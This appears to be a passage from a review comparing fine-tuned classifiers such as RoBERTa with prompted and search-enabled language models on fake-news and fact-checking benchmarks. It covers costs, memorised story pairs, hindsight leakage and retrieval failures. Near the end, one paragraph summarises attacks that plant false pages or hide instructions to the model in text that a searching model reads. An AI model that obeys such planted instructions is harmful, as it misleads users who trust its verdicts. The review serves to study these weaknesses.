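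Lee and colleagues also tried labels written for each topic, such as "outrage" and "endorse" for the water claim. Sonnet's macro F1 rose to 0.65, 0.52 and 0.54 on the three topics, compared with 0.69, 0.62 and 0.56 for RoBERTa. The average gap shrank from 0.20 to about 0.05. Vague wording probably explains much of Sonnet's poor result with the generic labels, since its F1 on "belief" rose to between 0.46 and 0.72 with the topic-specific ones. Lee and colleagues attribute the poor result to safety training that makes Sonnet less likely to call a comment misinformation, but it refused only five of the 900 comments.

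The difference in cost is much larger than the difference in accuracy. Labelling the 900 comments twice with Sonnet cost $2.80, or about $1,560 per million labels. RoBERTa could label a million comments in about two hours on one graphics processor. The speeds aren't strictly comparable, because the commercial models' times include network delays and a user can send many requests at once. A team that keeps its own copy of RoBERTa also knows its behaviour will stay the same, whereas a company can change or withdraw a model it hosts. But people have to label comments to train RoBERTa, and label more when a new claim appears.

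### 96% accuracy without evidence

Fine-tuning also improves large models, sometimes by a suspiciously large amount. *Fact4ac at the Financial Misinformation Detection Challenge Task* (Hoang and Nguyen, April 2026) describes the winning entry in a contest to label financial texts true or false without any reference material. Half the texts were true. The paper reports results for Qwen2.5 models of six sizes, and the results shown here are with a zero-shot prompt.

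| Weights | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 53% | 96% |
| 1.5 billion | 51% | 94% |
| 3 billion | 49% | 96% |
| 7 billion | 51% | 95% |
| 14 billion | 51% | 96% |
| 32 billion | 50% | 96% |

On the contest's private test set, the winning system reached 96.3%, while GPT-4.1 with two examples in its prompt reached 57.0%.

In one pair of texts, the true version reports that Hilton's shares had risen 11.2% since its last earnings report, and the false version is identical except that the figure is 0.6%. No reader could tell which is right without share prices, so it is unclear what the models could have learned from texts like these.

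A model that had trained on the 11.2% text, labelled true, could recognise the 0.6% text as an altered copy. Hoang and Nguyen split their development data at random, which can leave only one version of a story in the training data, and found that errors were concentrated on stories with neither version there. They deny that this points to memorisation and suggest that the models learned subtle signs of manipulation, such as faulty reasoning about causes, but they concede that a changed number leaves practically no such signs.

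Memorised pairs can't be the whole explanation if every true text has exactly one false copy. With 70% of the texts in training, about 70% of the test texts would have their partner there. A model that got all of those right and guessed on the rest would score

$$0.70 + 0.30 \times 0.5 = 85\%,$$

not 96%. Some stories may have more than two versions, or whatever produced the false texts may have left habits of wording that a model can detect. The result barely depends on model size, which suggests that knowledge of finance contributed little. Keeping all versions of a story on the same side of the split would show how much of the score survives.

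### A direction for falsehood

Instead of asking for a verdict, researchers can also measure a model's internal state. In August 2026, Barcelos, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Fact-Checking*, tested this on 11 models with between 270 million and 12 billion weights. They took each training claim, added the question of whether it was true or false, and completed it once with "True" and once with "False". The difference between the model's average internal vectors in the two cases,

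$$\mathbf{v} = \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{True}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{False}},$$

is the direction they use to detect falsehood. For a new claim with vector $\mathbf{h}$, they compute how far it lies along that direction, $\mathbf{h} \cdot \mathbf{v} / \|\mathbf{v}\|$, and a small neural network turns the result into a label. The projection leaves it only this one number to work with.

The method usually beat prompting on LIAR and on FACTors, a collection of claims from 39 fact-checking organisations. For a version of Gemma 3 with a billion weights, accuracy rose from 54% to 63% on LIAR and from 52% to 75% on FACTors. These figures follow the paper's results table, but its discussion swaps the two datasets. The gains were smaller for the largest model. On AVeriTeC, whose labels are based on evidence from the web, the largest model was slightly more accurate with prompting (72%) than with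 the method (69%).

Each test set had only 100 claims, so an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The small network had also trained on up to 200 labelled claims, while the zero-shot prompts contained none. A RoBERTa model fine-tuned on the same claims would have been a fairer baseline, but the comparison doesn't include one.

Directions from one dataset worked less well on another. Accuracy fell by 5% to 10% between LIAR and FACTors, and by up to 20% from AVeriTeC to FACTors. A universal direction for falsehood should transfer better. Barcelos and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't recover a verdict that depends on evidence outside the claim.

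### Prompted models and entertainment news

Prompted models don't learn a dataset's shortcuts by training on it, but they have their own biases. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, May 2026) tested four models, none with access to search, by asking them whether real articles from GossipCop were real or fake.

| Model | Real entertainment stories called fake | Real hard news called fake |
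|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20.9% | 12.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.5% | 7.4% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash raised few false alarms, with no clear gap between the genres. These rates don't measure how many fakes the models would catch.

Writing style doesn't seem to be the main cause of these errors. When Lai had 50 entertainment stories rewritten as hard news, GPT-5.2 labeled 16 of them fake, up from 11. In a sample of the errors, the models' explanations were often that claims about private life can't be verified or that celebrity journalism is inherently less trustworthy. Prompting DeepSeek to act as an entertainment fact-checker corrected 77 of 155 errors without lowering the share of fakes it caught, which was only about half. The same prompt barely helped GPT-5.2.

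DeepSeek's answers also changed between runs. On a second run with the same prompt and the randomness setting at zero, it changed its verdict on 94 of the 249 entertainment stories it had wrongly called fake. The rate over all articles should be lower, because the stories it got wrong probably include many borderline cases. A platform would still have trouble explaining to a publisher why the verdict on a story had changed.

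### What search adds

*Toward Verifiable Misinformation Detection* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of system on the same news data. It gave GPT-4o a web search tool, a list of credibility ratings for 2,847 sources and a tool for checking numbers.

| Accuracy | FakeNewsNet | LIAR | COVID-19 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 83.7% | 53.5% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4o, prompt only | 85.1% | 60.6% | 83.8% |
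| GPT-4o with all tools | 89.7% | 65.7% | 86.2% |

Removing web search while keeping the other tools lowered accuracy to 86.1% on FakeNewsNet and 61.5% on LIAR. Search therefore accounts for most of the gain over the plain prompt. GPT-4o was already more accurate than RoBERTa without search.

These figures may be unreliable. Cui and colleagues describe LIAR as having six grades, but RoBERTa's 53.5% is far above the usual six-grade scores of 20% to 40%. They also report 23,196 real and 21,417 fake articles in FakeNewsNet, but its two parts contain only 23,196 articles in total. When they describe the search tool, they don't mention filtering out fact-checking sites, so searches may have returned the verdicts behind many of the labels.

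Other comparisons include either these classifiers or language models that search, but not both. In *Verify as You Go* (2026), a GPT-4 system that searches repeatedly beat eleven other systems, all evidence-based or prompted, on PolitiFact and LIAR. *MANTIS* compares its fine-tuned encoders with prompted models as recent as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but those models did not search. No published test appears to compare a 2026 model that searches with a fine-tuned RoBERTa, XLNet or DeBERTa, or an ensemble of them, on the same articles.

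Results for newer models come from related tasks, and some are impressive:

- In *SciTrue* (2026), Claude Fable 5 judged scientific claims against a table or figure supplied with them. Its F1 was 86.3 on single claims and 97.7 on a task that amounts to choosing between two options.
- *NewsBench* (2026) put 3,135 prompts about news to four models with search. No false claim turned up in 91.1% of the answers from GPT-5.5.
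- In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), which tested models on facts that change over time, search raised accuracy at checking claims by between 27 and 42 percentage points, depending on the model.

None of these three results is a fake news detection score, so they can't be compared with RoBERTa's 98% on the COVID-19 posts. The gain from search is the most relevant because it comes from testing the same models on the same claims with and without search.

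Large language models make mistakes even when given evidence. *LiveFact* (2026) gave GPT-5.2 evidence that contradicted 1,390 claims from November 2025. The model labelled 83% of them fake and missed about 233.

### Did the model check the claim or find the answer?

A high score with search can also come from finding a published verdict. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on about 6,100 PolitiFact claims, using six grades of truth. Standard models without search scored a macro F1 of roughly 0.1 to 0.3. Search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but 46% of its answers linked to the PolitiFact article that contained the verdict. Gemini 2.0 did worse with search than without it and almost never cited a source. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these.

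DeVerna and colleagues then gave the models summaries of PolitiFact's articles, each ending with the verdict. For 98% of claims, the six summaries retrieved included the right one, and GPT-4o's F1 reached 0.90 in the best configuration. This is a good result for matching a claim to an existing fact-check, which is useful because false claims often return, but it is almost no evidence of how well the models would judge a claim that nobody has checked.

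Models can also answer from what they learned in pretraining. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, tested Qwen3-14B on AVeriTeC claims without evidence, first with the original wording and then with names replaced by placeholders. The share of true claims that it labelled correctly fell from 42% to 13%. For example, its confidence that Kanye West was running for president in 2020 fell from 1.00 to 0.00. Overall accuracy fell only from 71% to 68%, because most of the claims are false and the model now labelled nearly all of them false.

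This is strong evidence that the model relied on memory, but weaker evidence that it relied on hindsight. Nobody could judge the claim without the name, and the candidacy may well have been public knowledge when the claim appeared. Lu and Setiawan ran the same test on GPT-2-XL, whose training text ends in 2017, and its answers didn't shift towards "false". But GPT-2-XL did worse than a model that always answers "false", so it had little knowledge to draw on even when names were included.

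Using only claims from after a model's training cutoff doesn't fully solve the problem. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) examined claims that fact-checkers reviewed in late 2025 and found that models could judge some of them from older facts, such as established policies. Using real background knowledge is legitimate, but a test made of such claims won't show how well a model judges claims about new events.

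A model that can search may also find evidence published after the claim it is checking. In April 2020, Facebook removed posts claiming that COVID-19 was made in a laboratory, and in May 2021 it allowed them again because scientists and officials had begun to take the idea more seriously. A system tested on such a claim today can read what people wrote after the claim appeared. Lu and Setiawan removed fact-checking sites from AVeriTeC's evidence, recovered publication dates where they could, and compared Qwen3-14B's accuracy with and without the later pages.

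| Claims | Number | Earlier evidence only | All evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier evidence found | 1,361 | 74.6% | 83.5% |
| Some earlier evidence found | 1,152 | 82.4% | 85.5% |
| All | 2,513 | 78.2% | 84.4% |

In the first row, the model had no evidence to read under the stricter rule, so only the second row compares two sets of evidence. The 3.1-point gap in that row is an upper limit on the effect of hindsight, because the procedure also discarded pages without a usable date. With no evidence for any claim, the model's accuracy was 75.3%, so earlier evidence added about three points overall and the rest of the evidence added another six.

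### Missing, unreliable and planted evidence

Fact-checking systems that search can fail at several steps, and the most common point of failure depends on the dataset. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) traced each error to the step where it occurred. On one dataset, the model had all the reference evidence for 56 of its 62 errors. On AVeriTeC, the evidence was missing from the document store for 37 errors, search failed to find it for 28, and the model had all the cited pages for only 20. A better model would help most on the first dataset, and a better document store would help most on AVeriTeC.

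*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) found that replacing retrieved documents with the correct evidence raised language models' accuracy by 14 to 22 points. Retrieved documents improved accuracy on AVeriTeC but lowered it on ClimateCheck, a set of climate claims, so poor evidence can be worse than none. In *WildSEEK* (2026), turning on search did not meaningfully change the factual accuracy of answers from GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Claude. The gains in *Retrieved but Not Read* may be large partly because it tested models on facts that had changed, where their older knowledge is most likely to be wrong.

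Accuracy also depends on how thoroughly a model reads its sources. *Retrieved but Not Read* found that open models gave out-of-date answers about sports 20% of the time when they relied on the short previews in search results, and 2% of the time (1 of 48 answers) when they cited a page they had opened.

Good sources don't guarantee accurate answers. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest source quality in *NewsBench*, but 41% of its answers contained at least one false claim. Its answers contained 17 claims on average, and 4.3% of those claims were false, so the 41% figure is partly due to the length of the answers.

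Stricter scoring lowers the numbers further. In *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*, Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026) counted a verdict as correct only if the evidence behind it was good enough. The winning system scored 0.5455. A text-only classifier couldn't score under that rule because it supplies no evidence.

Someone who wants a false story to pass as true can also publish pages for the language model to find when it searches. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reviews attacks that plant false documents, push them up the search rankings or hide instructions to the model in the text. A fine-tuned classifier that reads only the article avoids these attacks, but rewriting the article can still fool it.

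Breaking news is the hardest case, and people already use chatbots to check it. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 29,294 posts on X that users had asked the chatbot Grok about. Grok replied after a median of 59 seconds, and 84% of the posts never received a Community Note of any kind. When X displayed a note, it appeared a median of 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. These figures measure speed and coverage, not accuracy. In the first minutes there may be no reliable report to find. Lu and Setiawan point out that if false claims usually spread before good evidence against them exists, every system that depends on evidence is limited, however well it searches.
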